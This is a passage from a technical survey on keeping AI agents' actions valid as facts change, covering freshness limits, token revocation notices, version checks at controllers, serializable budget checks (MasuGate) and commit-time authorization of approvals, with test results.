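An adaptive policy takes account of the current state as well. Chang derives one such limit for a value that wanders at random, with no tendency to rise or fall:

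maximum age = (distance to the limit)² ÷ (σ²z²)

Here σ measures how far the value typically moves in one unit of time, and z depends on the acceptable risk. For a 5% risk, z is about 1.645 and z² is about 2.71. Suppose a river is 30 cm below the level at which a boat can't pass, and its level typically moves 10 cm in an hour. The agent can rely on the observation for 900 ÷ (100 × 2.71), or about 3.3 hours. At 15 cm below, the time falls to about 50 minutes. Halving the distance cuts the time to a quarter, whereas in the shield of Shraga and colleagues it would cut the time only in half.

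This time limit applies to an instantaneous action, but a boat trip takes time, and the channel has to stay open throughout. For a value that wanders in this way, the chance of crossing the limit at some point during a period is exactly twice the chance of being beyond it at the end. At the same 5% risk, the river observation 30 cm below the limit therefore stays valid for only about 2.3 hours, including the trip itself.

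The adaptive policy did not clearly win in Chang's tests. In the first, each policy decided when the agent should make new observations in the same 80 simulated missions:

| When the agent observes again | Actions on stale facts | Cost of observing | Opportunities acted on | People rescued per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 600 seconds | 0.22% | 2.7 | 99.1% | 201.2 |
| Adaptive | 0.06% | 3.8 | 97.2% | 198.0 |
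| Clock based on predicted validity | 6.57% | 67.8 | 97.7% | 202.0 |

The adaptive policy acted on stale facts least often, but it also held back from acting more often than the fixed-interval policy and rescued about three fewer people per mission. The fixed-interval policy had by far the most stale actions and still rescued the most people, so a low rate of stale actions doesn't by itself mean a better result.

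In a second test, in a different simulator, the adaptive policy with the 240- and 420-second limits cut stale actions from 1.6 to 0.6 per mission and raised the number of people rescued from 2.6 to 3.2, compared with observing every 600 seconds. It also made fewer observations, but took almost three minutes longer to detect sudden changes. Because its maximum ages were shorter than 600 seconds, the test can't separate the effect of adapting from that of the stricter limits.

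Most designers should probably start with action-specific limits. These limits need less data than an adaptive policy, and an auditor can check them without reconstructing a volatility estimate. An adaptive limit becomes attractive when the gate can measure a margin and the fixed limits cause many needless refusals.

Under any policy, an observation is at least as old as the time it took to arrive. Suppose a drone needs 15 minutes to report the river's level, and the last report put it 10 cm below the limit. With the same random movement as before, there is about a 2.3% chance that the river is already above the limit when the report arrives. Chang proves that, in this model, neither more frequent reports nor better predictions from the same reports can remove that risk. The agent can reduce it only by finding a faster source, waiting for a larger margin or choosing a safer route.

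### Access tokens and revocation notices

Token lifetimes have long served as freshness windows for permissions. When a person or an agent logs in, an identity service issues an *access token*. Other services accept the token until it expires, without querying the identity service on every request. In an example from API Evangelist, a token lasts an hour and the user is fired after forty minutes. Under OAuth, the common standard for such tokens, nobody notifies the service that accepts the token, so the token can keep working for another twenty minutes.

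A five-minute token would reduce this to at most five minutes, but only if the identity service rechecks the facts at each renewal, and it would require twelve times as many renewals. If the service renews the token from a copy of the staff list that updates every night, a one-minute-old token may rely on information that is almost a day old. A service can also use an optional extension to OAuth to check with the issuer whether a token is still active, but this is a live read and is subject to the same delays and outages as any other.

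A gate can subscribe to changes instead of waiting for the token to expire or repeatedly checking it. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* (2025) defines how one organization sends signed security notices to another. The sender can push each notice, or the receiver can poll for new ones. Polling is the default, so the receiver has to request push delivery.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the notices themselves, which can concern "human or robotic users", devices or sessions. They include notices that a session has been revoked, a password has changed, or a device no longer meets the security rules. Another type gives the new value when information in a token, such as a role, changes.

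A notice can include both the time of the change and the time the sender issued the notice. In the standard's example of a revoked session, these are 168 seconds apart. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a gate shouldn't assume that a newly received notice describes a change that has just happened. The agent may have lacked permission for anything it did during those 168 seconds or while the notice was in transit. The time of the change is generally optional, and without it an investigator can't tell which earlier actions to review.

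Notices can also arrive late or not at all. The OpenID Foundation's *Make event queueing explicit* (2025) describes three steps: somebody reports an event to the sender, the sender queues it, and the sender delivers it or the receiver collects it. Pausing the stream of notices stops only the third step, so a revocation can sit in the queue while the gate keeps accepting the token. The draft *OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2024) requires the sender to state how many notices it can keep during a pause, or for how long. Once that limit is passed, some notices may be permanently lost.

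The framework lets the sender pause, disable or delete a stream if the receiver is inactive for longer than a timeout the sender sets. With push delivery, receiving notices doesn't count as activity, so the receiver has to call the sender's management interface from time to time, even if everything is working. The sender must announce a pause or shutdown, but a receiver that is offline at that moment may miss the announcement.

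A gate that has received no notice for ten minutes therefore can't tell whether nobody has lost permission or the stream has broken. The framework lets a receiver request a test message, called a verification event, over the same stream. A gate could request one every minute and stop relying on long-lived tokens if none arrives. Receiving the test message shows that the stream was working at that moment, but not that every earlier notice arrived. Checking for missed notices would require a way to detect gaps, as in Meta's Skybridge. The sender may also limit how often the receiver can request a test, and the management interface that handles these requests is recommended but optional.

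The gate also needs a list of the notices to expect. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), a July draft, covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in device compliance, but implementations don't have to support all of them. Each stream's configuration lists the types of notice the sender will deliver. If role changes are not on that list, an agent can lose its administrator role without the gate receiving a notice.

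Notices and token lifetimes work best together. Suppose an administrator's revocation is equally likely to come at any point in a token's life, 99% of notices arrive within five seconds and the other 1% never arrive. The exposure after a revocation is then roughly:

| Method | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no notices | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| One-hour token with notices | 23 seconds | 1 hour |
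| Five-minute token, no notices | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Five-minute token with notices | 6 seconds | 5 minutes |

Notices greatly reduce the average exposure but not the longest, because a notice can get lost, and then only the token's lifetime limits the harm.

### What an age check can't detect

D'Agati and colleagues tested a gate that checked only a command's age. They made RESUME commands obsolete by pausing the line after the planner had built them but before their release. The gate released all of them, while gates that also read the current state released none.

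A shorter window would have left less time for a pause to go unnoticed, but no window can rule out an unnoticed pause. The gate can do that only by comparing the current state, or its version, with the one the decision relied on.

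## Checking that the snapshot still holds when the action runs

The conveyor's controller can keep a *version* number for the line's mode and increase it at every change, which lets the system catch a pause that an age check would miss. Suppose the gate reads RUN at version 41 and allows the restart. Just before the belt starts, the system compares 41 with the current version. If the operator has since paused the line, the current version is 42 and the system refuses the command. This check, called *version matching*, allows an action only if all the versions the decision used are still current.

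The idea comes from the *conditional write*, which keeps one program from overwriting another's changes. A web server can attach a tag to each version of a page. A program updating the page sends the tag back in an If-Match header, and the server applies the change only if the tag is still current. Databases and processors offer *compare-and-set*, which replaces a value only if it still equals an expected value supplied by the caller. The comparison and the write must be one indivisible step, or another program could change the value between them.

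A *fencing token* prevents a process that resumes after a long delay from overwriting the work of the process that replaced it. The token is a number that increases each time a new process takes over, and the storage system rejects any write whose token is lower than the highest it has received. If the plans in the DynamoDB outage had carried such tokens, and the system that stored the addresses had compared them at every write, the delayed process could not have overwritten the newer plan.

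D'Agati and colleagues point out that in all of these methods, the system that owns the data compares a version that it controls. An agent's action is often harder to protect because the facts that justify it may be in a different system from the thing it changes. For example, RESUME starts a belt, but the permission to start it may depend on the line's mode, the gripper and a production order.

### Versions in two agent designs

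*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway between agents and business applications. When an agent asks to change data, such as permanently deleting a transaction, the gateway by default creates a draft for a person to approve. The agent can first request a preview of the impact, which comes with a hash of the tool, its parameters and the impact. This hash stops the agent from previewing one request and submitting another, but it doesn't fully protect against changes to the transaction while the draft waits for approval.

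For that, Zhu and colleagues add an optional *state witness*:

w = H(C(W(t, x)))

Here t is the tool and x its parameters. W returns a small snapshot of the relevant state (such as a version number), C puts the snapshot into canonical form, and H hashes it. The gateway recomputes the witness at execution. If the two hashes differ, it must refuse with the code `agent.precondition_failed` and cause no side effects. The agent should then request a new preview and a new approval instead of retrying.

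Which changes the witness can detect depends on W. The specification's examples are version numbers and similar tags. If an implementation hashed the transaction's values instead, and somebody changed the amount from $100 to $50 and back, the hash would match again and the gateway would not detect the change. Zhu and colleagues exclude the state witness from the core protocol claims they evaluate, so their results are not evidence that it works.

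Shajari puts a version on the agent's authority, which includes its permitted actions, value limits and degree of autonomy. This version, the *authority epoch*, advances only when the authority itself changes. Each order carries the epoch in which the system authorized it, and the gate rejects the order if the epoch has since changed. A rejected order can go ahead only after a complete new authorization.

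In one of Shajari's tests, the evidence behind a trading agent's authority applied only to normal markets. When the simulated market left that range, the system cut the agent's order limit from $10,000 to $1,000, withdrew its permission to trade live, and moved from epoch 1 to epoch 2. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the authority under epoch 3. An order from epoch 1 would therefore still fail, even though the agent could now place a new order of the same kind. In another test, the gate rejected an order from an earlier epoch before it reached the simulated broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not change the epoch, and an already authorized action remained valid.

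One epoch covers the agent's whole authority, so a change to its right to borrow money would also invalidate a pending purchase that needs no loan. However, withdrawing the approval for a single order does not change the epoch. Shajari proposes a separate version for that case but has not implemented it.

### Which changes should count

A version that advances too often causes *false revocations*, which are refusals of actions that are still valid. Suppose the restart requires RUN mode, an open gripper and a motor below 80 °C. D'Agati and colleagues compare three scopes that a version could have:

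- All state. Every update to the shared store advances the version.
- The *read set*, the particular facts that the rule refers to. Here these are the mode, the gripper's state and the motor's temperature, and the version advances when one of them changes value.
- The truth of each condition. The version advances only when a condition such as "motor below 80 °C" becomes true or false.

The scopes respond differently to events that occur while the restart waits:

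| Event | All state | Read set | Truth of each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another station reports its air pressure | New version | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The controller reports RUN again | New version | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The motor warms from 61 to 62 °C | New version | New version | Unchanged |
| The operator pauses the line | New version | New version | New version |

Only the pause should stop the restart. Checking one version number for all state would also stop it in the other three cases, and checking one for only the state the decision read would still stop it when the motor warms by one degree.

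The gate has to identify the facts in the read set. XAIR, the prototype of D'Agati and colleagues, accepts only simple comparisons such as `line.state == 'RUN'`, joined by "and", so it can identify them from the text of the rule. That would be harder for a rule written as an ordinary program, which may read different facts depending on what it has already read.

A read set also can't protect a fact that nobody has listed. When a planner left out the condition on the line's mode, XAIR released the restart commands after every pause. Once the operator's policy added that condition to every restart, XAIR blocked all of those commands.

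### A pause that somebody has undone

Suppose the restart waits a minute in a queue after the gate has validated it. The times are invented:

| Time (s) | Event | Mode | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gate validates the restart | RUN | 41 |
| 10 | Operator pauses the line | PAUSED | 42 |
| 40 | Operator resumes the line | RUN | 43 |
| 60 | Gate makes its last check | RUN | 43 |

A gate that only rechecks the conditions reads RUN again and releases the command, while a gate that compares versions finds version 43 instead of 41 and blocks the command. A version number that changes only when the condition becomes true or false also works here, because "the line is in RUN mode" became false and then true again.

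Comparing versions can detect the pause only if the PAUSED state reached the store. If the controller sends its mode once a minute and the whole pause falls between two messages, the version in the store does not change.

The check also depends on when the system records the version. XAIR records it when the gate validates the request, not when the planner reads the state. If the operator pauses and resumes the line while the language model is still working on its proposal, the version is already 43 at validation and still 43 at the last check, so the restart goes through. The age limit keeps the time between reading and validation short but doesn't detect changes during it. The gate could detect them only if the planner received the version together with the mode and included it in the request.

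Refusing an action because the state changed and then changed back is only sometimes right. It makes sense if an operator stopped the line to clear a jam and then restarted it, but there is little reason to cancel a customer's refund because an accountant mistyped the customer's address and corrected it a moment later.

### How often a version check refuses a valid action

Let Δ be the delay between the two readings of the version, and λ the average rate at which harmless changes advance it. If these changes occur independently of each other and of the request, at a constant rate, the chance of at least one during the delay follows from the formula for freshness windows. There it gave the chance of missing a change, and here it gives the chance of refusing a valid action because of a change that didn't matter:

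P(false revocation) = 1 − exp(−λΔ)

Suppose the delay is 20 ms. If the version covers all state and the store receives 100 unrelated updates a second, λΔ = 100 × 0.02 = 2, and the gate refuses about 86% of valid requests. If the version covers only the read set, and one of those facts changes every ten seconds on average, λΔ = 0.002 and the gate refuses about 0.2%.

Many sensors report at fixed intervals instead of at random. A request that arrives at a random moment between two such reports has a chance of min(1, λΔ) of meeting at least one during the delay. With 100 reports a second, there is one every 10 ms, so every 20 ms delay contains a report and the gate refuses everything. The two formulas agree when changes are rare:

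| Changes that advance the version | λΔ for a 20 ms delay | Refused, random changes | Refused, periodic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a second | 2 | 86% | 100% |
| 20 a second | 0.4 | 33% | 40% |
| One every ten seconds | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The delay matters as much as the rate. If a request waits ten minutes for a person's approval, even one change every ten seconds makes a refusal practically certain. With one change a day, the chance of refusal is only about 0.7%. Version matching therefore suits long approvals when the underlying facts rarely change, as with a supplier's bank details. For a motor's temperature, the version would have to change only when the condition being checked becomes true or false, not with every new reading.

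### Why the owner has to make the last check

Like the repeated reads in the conveyor timeline, a version check in the shared store has two gaps that a faster gate can't remove. The store lags behind the controller, and a pause can come after the check, while the command is on its way to the machine.

XAIR has a stricter mode in which the store compares the version and records the authorization in one indivisible step. Every update to the store then comes either before this step, in which case the store refuses the authorization, or after it, so an auditor has an exact order of events. However, the command still has to travel to the controller, and a pause during that time is recorded but does not stop the belt.

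The controller can close this unprotected interval by checking the version itself when it acts. In effect, the gate sends "RESUME if the mode is still at version 41". An industrial controller runs its program in a short repeating cycle called a *scan*. In a single scan, it compares 41 with its own counter and starts the belt if they match. A pause before that scan will have changed the counter, so the belt won't start, and a later pause stops the belt in the usual way. D'Agati and colleagues call this a *version-conditional command*.

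A simpler alternative is a *local interlock*, in which the controller checks that the mode is RUN before starting the belt. This prevents a start on a paused line, but the controller still accepts a command after the line has been paused and resumed, because the mode is RUN again.

The version-conditional command works only under certain assumptions:

- Only the controller changes the line's mode.
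- The version advances whenever a fact that the rule reads changes.
- The store receives each value together with its version. If it combined the old value RUN with the new version 42, the gate would approve the restart, and the controller would find a matching version on a paused line.
- No version number returns while an old request may still carry it, even after the controller restarts.
- The comparison and the start of the action happen in the same scan.

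The program that D'Agati and colleagues wrote for an industrial controller only partly meets the fourth assumption. Its counter returns to zero when the controller restarts, and also after about 327 seconds, when it runs out of numbers. This didn't affect their tests, because the requests expired much sooner and no controller restarted. A real plant would need a larger counter and a second number that changes at every restart.

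The guarantee also covers only the facts that the controller owns. If the restart depends on a production order in the factory's scheduling system as well, and somebody cancels the order just before the scan, the belt starts anyway. A distributed transaction could hold both values fixed until the belt has started, but XAIR doesn't provide one, and it would make the line wait for the scheduling system. It is more practical to put the last check in the system whose changes are the most dangerous to miss. For the conveyor this is the controller, because missing a cancelled order wastes some material, while restarting a paused line can injure the person clearing the jam.

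In office software, the strength of the last check depends on what the other system supports. Shajari describes several arrangements. If the epoch and the account are in the same database, one transaction can compare the epoch and change the account. If an outside provider compares the epoch itself, it can reject a stale order. If the provider doesn't support this, the gate can only check right before the call, and a change can still happen before the provider accepts the order. Shajari tested only a comparison in a local gateway, so those results don't show what happens between the gate's check and the provider's acceptance.

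### How the XAIR study tested the checks

D'Agati and colleagues tested XAIR in six set-ups:

- All components on one server
- The same kind of server, with processor cores reserved for each component
- Separate containers on one server, with an artificial network delay
- A server and an Apple computer on a wide-area connection
- A Raspberry Pi 4 and an Apple computer on Wi-Fi
- A single embedded board, either a Raspberry Pi 4 or a VisionFive 2

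Most tests that needed a controller used an emulated one with a 10 ms scan. Another test used a controller program running on OpenPLC, open-source software that does the job of an industrial controller.

The experimenters compared XAIR with releasing every command directly, checking only the command's age, using local caches, and using Open Policy Agent with and without versions. At the controller, the local interlock was the baseline for the version-conditional command. Before each run, they decided which commands should go through. In some trials they paused the line after building the command. In others everything stayed valid, so a gate that refused every command would have failed those trials.

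Some results follow from the design. A gate that compares versions can't release a command whose version has changed, so a score of zero shows only that the software met its specification. The length of the unprotected interval, the rate of false revocations and the speed are more informative because they could have turned out differently.

### Stale releases and missed pauses

A local cache that never refreshed its data led to the release of every obsolete command. A cache that received notices of changes failed only for commands that arrived before the notice. XAIR released no obsolete commands in this test.

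To test undone pauses, the researchers paused and resumed the line while the gate was waiting to make its last check. In the container set-up, XAIR released all 250 commands without versions and none with read-set or truth versions. Each type of gate released all 125 valid commands. Open Policy Agent also released all 250 commands without versions and none with read-set versions. These results follow from the design, but they show that the protection comes from the version rather than anything specific to XAIR.

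In the container set-up, the gate handed the command to the middleware a median of 1 to 2 ms after the last check in the store. On the embedded boards, the median was about 4 ms. Recording the authorization in the same step as the check didn't shorten this interval and added 0.01 to 0.19 ms to the whole process. The interval was so short that none of the researchers' artificial changes landed in it, so this test measured only its length. By the earlier formula, with one harmful change a second, an interval of 1 to 2 ms would let through about one or two commands in a thousand.

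The gap was much longer when the controller owned the line's mode, because the store then had only a delayed copy. These are the results for the container set-up, with the ordinary recheck at the gate:

| Check after the gate | Belt started on a paused line | Belt started after an undone pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Local interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional command | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

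The two columns come from separate trials. In the trials with a pause and a resume, commands that got no further check also started the belt 277 times while the line was still paused. Every valid command went through in all three cases.

D'Agati and colleagues chose when to pause the line, and the failure rate depends on that choice, so the 567 failures don't mean that about half of all pauses would escape in a factory. Engineers can use the range of times at which a pause was likely to escape. In the container set-up, at least half of the pauses escaped if they came 6 to 16 ms after the planner submitted the command. On Wi-Fi the range was 20 to 40 ms. On the wide-area connection it began at 160 ms and continued to at least 200 ms, the longest time in the test.

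The OpenPLC program gave similar results. With no check at the controller, about one in six commands acted on a paused line, compared with none of 180 with the interlock and none of 180 with the version-conditional command.

### False revocations by version scope

For valid commands, the choice of scope made a large difference:

| Test | All state | Read set | Truth of each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
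| Containers, 20 unrelated updates a second | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Containers, 100 unrelated updates a second | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi 4, 100 unrelated updates a second | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| VisionFive 2, 100 unrelated updates a second | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded pressure signal, one reading every 10 ms | 37% | 37% | 0% |

The embedded boards refused more often because they were slower, which left more time for an update between the two reads of the version. The last row uses a recording from a hydraulic test rig, with a rule that the pressure must stay below a limit. The pressure never reached the limit, but it changed in almost every reading, so the read-set version was no better than a version for all state.

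The same problem can occur inside the controller. In one test on a single server, the emulated controller owned three fast variables besides the line's mode. When one version covered all four variables, the controller refused 37% of valid commands if each fast variable changed 20 times a second, 92% at 50 changes a second, and all of them at 100. With a version for the line's mode alone, it refused none of 800 valid commands. Both versions caught every undone pause, so the wider one added no protection.

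These update rates are high for many workplaces. In a replay of a month of a job shop's log at much higher speed, checks against a single version covering all state rejected about 2% of valid decisions, while checks against the narrower versions rejected none.

The formula predicted the rates to within 3.5 to 6.7 percentage points in most set-ups and to within 13 points on the embedded boards, where its predictions were usually too low. For each comparison, D'Agati and colleagues used whichever form of the formula, random or periodic, fitted better, so an engineer who must choose one in advance should expect larger errors.

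Truth versions had the fewest false revocations, but they require the store to re-evaluate the affected conditions at every update. In one test, the store received 100 updates a second, each changing a tenth of the facts that the registered conditions used. It kept up with 10 conditions, but processed only 53 updates a second with 1,000 conditions and about 5 with 10,000, where the median update took 206 ms. A different data layout kept up with 1,000 conditions but processed only about 11 updates a second with 10,000.

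This delay can undo the benefit, because a pause does not change the version until the store processes it. The researchers did not measure how many stale commands would get through during the delay. A sensible compromise is to use truth versions only for fast signals, such as pressure, and read-set versions for facts like the line's mode.

### Speed and limits

XAIR validated 148 to 168 requests a second on one core of an embedded board, about a sixth of its speed on reserved server cores. A typical request took about 6 ms. The store, the gateway and the program that generated the requests each had a separate core. The measurement covers validation but not the release of the command. This rate is more than enough for a planner that takes a second to produce each proposal.

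All the controllers were software with no physical inputs or outputs, and the "effect" in the OpenPLC test was a changed number in a register, not a moving belt. For results that depend on timing, the container set-up had five independent rounds of tests and the other set-ups had one each. XAIR ran as a single process with no backup, and it did not authenticate the planners or the systems that wrote to the store. D'Agati and colleagues assume that planners may be faulty but not malicious.

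XAIR also doesn't claim to certify physical safety. It can establish that the line is in RUN mode and the gripper is open. But if a person is standing next to the belt and no rule covers that, the restart still passes every version check.

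## Shared limits, waiting approvals and revoked permission

Version checks protect a command against changes that others make, such as an operator's pause. When several agents share a limit, the harmful change can be another agent's action that the same gate has just allowed.

In Peng's example, a team may spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Agent A tries to transfer one credit from Alice's account, and agent B tries to transfer one from Bob's. The rule blocks any transfer that would take the team's spending for the day above 10 credits.

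| Step | Event | Team's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads 9 for agent A and allows the transfer | 9 |
| 2 | Gate reads 9 for agent B and allows the transfer | 9 |
| 3 | A's transfer goes through | 10 |
| 4 | B's transfer goes through | 11 |

Both decisions were correct for the team total the gate read, but they conflict because both transfers increase that total. The conflict is easy to miss because the transfers change different records, Alice's balance and Bob's. A system that checks only whether two processes change the same record won't detect it.

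Putting each check and its transfer into one database transaction doesn't necessarily help. Many databases offer *snapshot isolation*, where each transaction reads from a snapshot taken when it starts. The database cancels a transaction only if it tries to change a row that another transaction has changed since then. Suppose the database stores every transfer as a new row and calculates the team's spending by adding up the transfers from the last 24 hours. Both transactions get a sum of 9. Each adds its own row and debits its own account, so they change different rows and both succeed. Database engineers call this error *write skew*.

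Snapshot isolation would catch the conflict if both transactions had to update a single row holding the team's total. A stricter setting, *serializable* isolation, catches it in either design because it guarantees a result that the transactions could have produced by running one at a time.

Peng accepts that a hand-written serializable transaction would solve the budget problem. But the spending rule would then be part of the code that moves the money, so changing a 24-hour limit to a seven-day one would mean editing that code.

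### A condition for correct decisions

Peng defines a correctness condition called *policy-state serializability*. The policy state is the set of facts that the rules may read, here the team's spending and its limit. The condition holds if the finished operations can be ordered so that each decision is correct for the policy state immediately before it, and the sequence produces the same effects and final state as the real run.

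In symbols, let Sᵢ be the policy state before operation i. The function Qᵢ reads the values that the rule needs, and Pᵢ applies the rule to the request and those values:

dᵢ = Pᵢ(reqᵢ, Qᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ))

If the decision dᵢ is "allow", the effect Eᵢ produces the next state. If it is "deny", nothing changes:

Sᵢ₊₁ = Eᵢ(Sᵢ, reqᵢ) if dᵢ = allow
Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if dᵢ = deny

If A runs first, the state goes from 9 to 10, and the rule then blocks B because 10 + 1 is more than 10. If B runs first, the rule blocks A. Neither order allows both transfers, so the run in the table violates the condition.

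The order must also respect real time, so an operation that finished before another began must come first. Suppose an administrator lowers the team's limit at 9:00 and an agent makes a transfer at 10:00 that exceeds the new limit. Without the real-time rule, the transfer could be justified by placing it before the change. A gate makes this mistake when it checks the transfer against an old replica that still has the previous limit.

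### How MasuGate finds and prevents the conflict

Peng's prototype, MasuGate, prevents the conflict by having the system that owns the budget declare what each rule reads and what each action changes. The declarations use *scopes*, names for parts of the policy state, such as `team-budget:research`. Reading the team's spending and making a transfer both involve this scope, so MasuGate can detect that one agent's transfer affects another agent's decision, even though the two transfers touch different accounts.

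Let Rᴾ be the scopes that the rule reads, and let Rᴱ and Wᴱ be the scopes that the action reads and writes. MasuGate must protect all of them:

Rᴾ ∪ Rᴱ ∪ Wᴱ ⊆ protected scopes

For A's transfer, MasuGate locks the team's budget, reads the spending, applies the rule, makes the transfer and only then releases the lock. B waits for the lock. When B gets it, the spending is 10, so the rule blocks B's transfer. An agent that spends another team's budget needs a different lock and can continue in the meantime.

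Declaring too many scopes is safe but makes agents wait unnecessarily, much as an overly broad version causes false revocations. Leaving out a needed scope removes the protection. A script that edits the budget directly in the database also removes it, because MasuGate can coordinate only the changes that pass through it.

MasuGate can also use *reservations*. A reservation takes a credit out of the available amount before the transfer happens. The transfer can use the reserved credit once, and cancelling the reservation makes the credit available again.

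Peng tested these methods with 256 transfers that all used the same budget, which had room for 50. The averages come from five runs:

| Method | Transfers made | Most stale decisions in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, then transfer | 79.4 | 30 |
| Cedar, with the spending supplied in the request | 80.8 | 31 |
| One lock for the whole system | 50 | 0 |
| Hand-written transactions | 50 | 0 |
| MasuGate with locks | 50 | 0 |
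| MasuGate with reservations | 50 | 0 |

Cedar is a policy engine that evaluates rules over the facts it receives with each request. Its decision was correct for the spending figure it received. The overspending happened because the integration let that figure go out of date before the transfer.

The speed measurements are more informative than the zeros, which follow from the design. In another test, 32 clients made 512 transfers spread over 16 budgets. When the protected step took almost no time, MasuGate with locks completed 88.9 transfers a second, about 13% fewer than a single lock for the whole system. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86.4 a second, but the single lock completed only 52.7 because transfers had to run one at a time. Hand-written transactions were about 7% faster than MasuGate at that delay, but MasuGate kept the rules out of the trusted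 code. Five typical policy changes required changing 4 lines of that code, compared with 22 for the hand-written version.

A third test simulated purchasing agents that shared team budgets and stock. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 of 256 purchases on average, but only 59.0 of them were valid. Omnigent, another governance system for agents, completed 107.6, of which 66.2 were valid. MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid. Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded an agent's daily cost limit, because its own cost guard checks and charges that limit in one step. It failed on the team budget and the stock, which it checked separately from the purchase.

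Scripts generated all of these requests without a language model, and Peng chose how often the requests conflicted. The tests therefore show how well each method handles conflicts, but not how often agents would cause them at a real company.

### An approval that waits for a person

A lock that lasts a few milliseconds is rarely a problem, but an approval can take hours. Suppose agent A wants to spend the team's last credit and needs a manager's approval. While the manager is in a meeting, agent B asks for the same credit. The system can handle this in several ways:

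- *Hold the budget.* B waits until the manager decides. If the manager approves A's request, B gets a refusal, and otherwise B can have the credit.
- *Reserve the credit.* B gets a refusal immediately and can look for an alternative. If the manager then rejects A's request, the credit becomes available again, but B has already had its refusal.
- *Recheck on approval.* B gets the credit. When the manager approves A's request, the system checks the budget again and refuses A.
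- *Let the request expire.* If the manager hasn't answered after, say, 30 minutes, A has to ask again. Expiry alone doesn't keep the credit for A during those 30 minutes.

Peng compared these methods, apart from expiry, in a test with a one-second approval. During the wait, 16 unrelated transfers and one competing transfer arrived:

| Method | Unrelated transfers during the wait | Competing transfer | Waiting approval |
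|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the whole system | 0 of 16 | Waits | Still usable |
| Recheck on approval | 16 of 16 | Goes through | Lost |
| Hold only the affected budget | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then refused | Still usable |
| Reserve the credit | 16 of 16 | Refused at once | Still usable |

Rechecking prevents the team from overspending, but it can waste the manager's time. In a larger test, where competitors always arrived before the approval, rechecking lost every waiting approval, while holds and reservations lost none.

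Holds and reservations slowed down other work when many approvals were pending at once. With up to eight teams, all unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait. With 64 teams, only 7.5% finished in time under holds and 12.4% under reservations, compared with 18.0% when MasuGate rechecked. Peng attributes the slowdown to queues in the prototype and the database. The simulated manager never rejected a request, so the test leaves out the main drawback of a reservation, which is refusing B because of a purchase that never happens.

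Reservations work best for things that can be set aside, such as money, stock or seats. They should expire, or a manager who never answers could block part of the budget indefinitely. Other facts have to stay free to change. If a restart is waiting for a supervisor's approval, a hold on the line's mode would prevent the operator from pausing the line until the supervisor answered. The gate should let the operator pause the line, and it should recheck the mode afterwards.

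*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, and a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. Checking the amount again before payment is enough to catch this, but in other cases a recheck can be too narrow.

In their other, harder example, a senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines for a commercial property and approves the policy. Before the agent issues it, an inspection finds a fourth exception. If the gate only checks whether a senior underwriter has approved the policy, the check still passes, even though the underwriter has never considered the fourth exception.

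Bhadane and colleagues therefore separate the *approval*, which records a decision, from the *allowance*, which is the controller's permission to act on it. The allowance lapses if any fact behind the approval changes, and it stays lapsed even if the old value returns. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, their controller identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the approved actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck an approval, so the replay doesn't show an advantage over other gates that check just before acting.

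*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a running coding agent with several sessions. One session queued a file change for approval. Another session then got its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. The approval for the first change was still in force and named the right user, file and operation, so the change ran and overwrote the newer version. This happened in one live run. In a separate controlled test, checking the file's version just before writing blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

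### When the approval changes and the file doesn't

In the coding agent's case, the approval stayed in force while the file changed. Santos-Grueiro describes the reverse, where an agent prepares a software release and the owner then revokes the only approval for it. A version check on the software, its destination and its specification passes because none of them has changed. The release goes ahead without permission, because the approval belongs to a different service and revoking it doesn't change the software's version.

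Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that action. For an agent that wants to change the status of a support ticket, a justification can include these parts:

| Part | What the system checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is in force and names this exact action | Approval 3 for ticket 42 |
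| Premise | The facts behind the approval are still current | Ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependency | Required earlier steps have finished | The review is final |
| Binding | The request matches what the approval covers | Same ticket, operation and content |
| Eligibility | This worker or branch may still act | Nobody has cancelled the branch |

A policy always requires the grant and the binding, and can leave out other parts that don't apply. The important rule is that all the parts must belong to the same justification:

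authorized ⇔ there is a justification J such that every required part of J is valid

A weaker check might require only that, for every part, some justification has a valid version of it. Santos-Grueiro shows how this goes wrong. Somebody gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it:

| Justification | Approval | Ticket version it was given for | Valid now? |
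|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | In force | 7, outdated | No |
| Approval 4 | Revoked | 8, current | No |

The weaker check combines the live approval from the first row with the current version from the second. Both are genuine and up to date, but no approval still in force covers a change to version 8.

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's prototype, prevents this by requiring every piece of evidence to carry the identifier of the justification it belongs to. This works only if issuers are honest and never reuse an identifier. Mixing evidence this way has appeared only in examples that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so nobody knows how common it is in practice.

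An action needs only one complete justification, even when several exist. If two managers have each approved the same change and one withdraws, the other's approval is still enough. A system that checked only the withdrawn approval would refuse a valid action.

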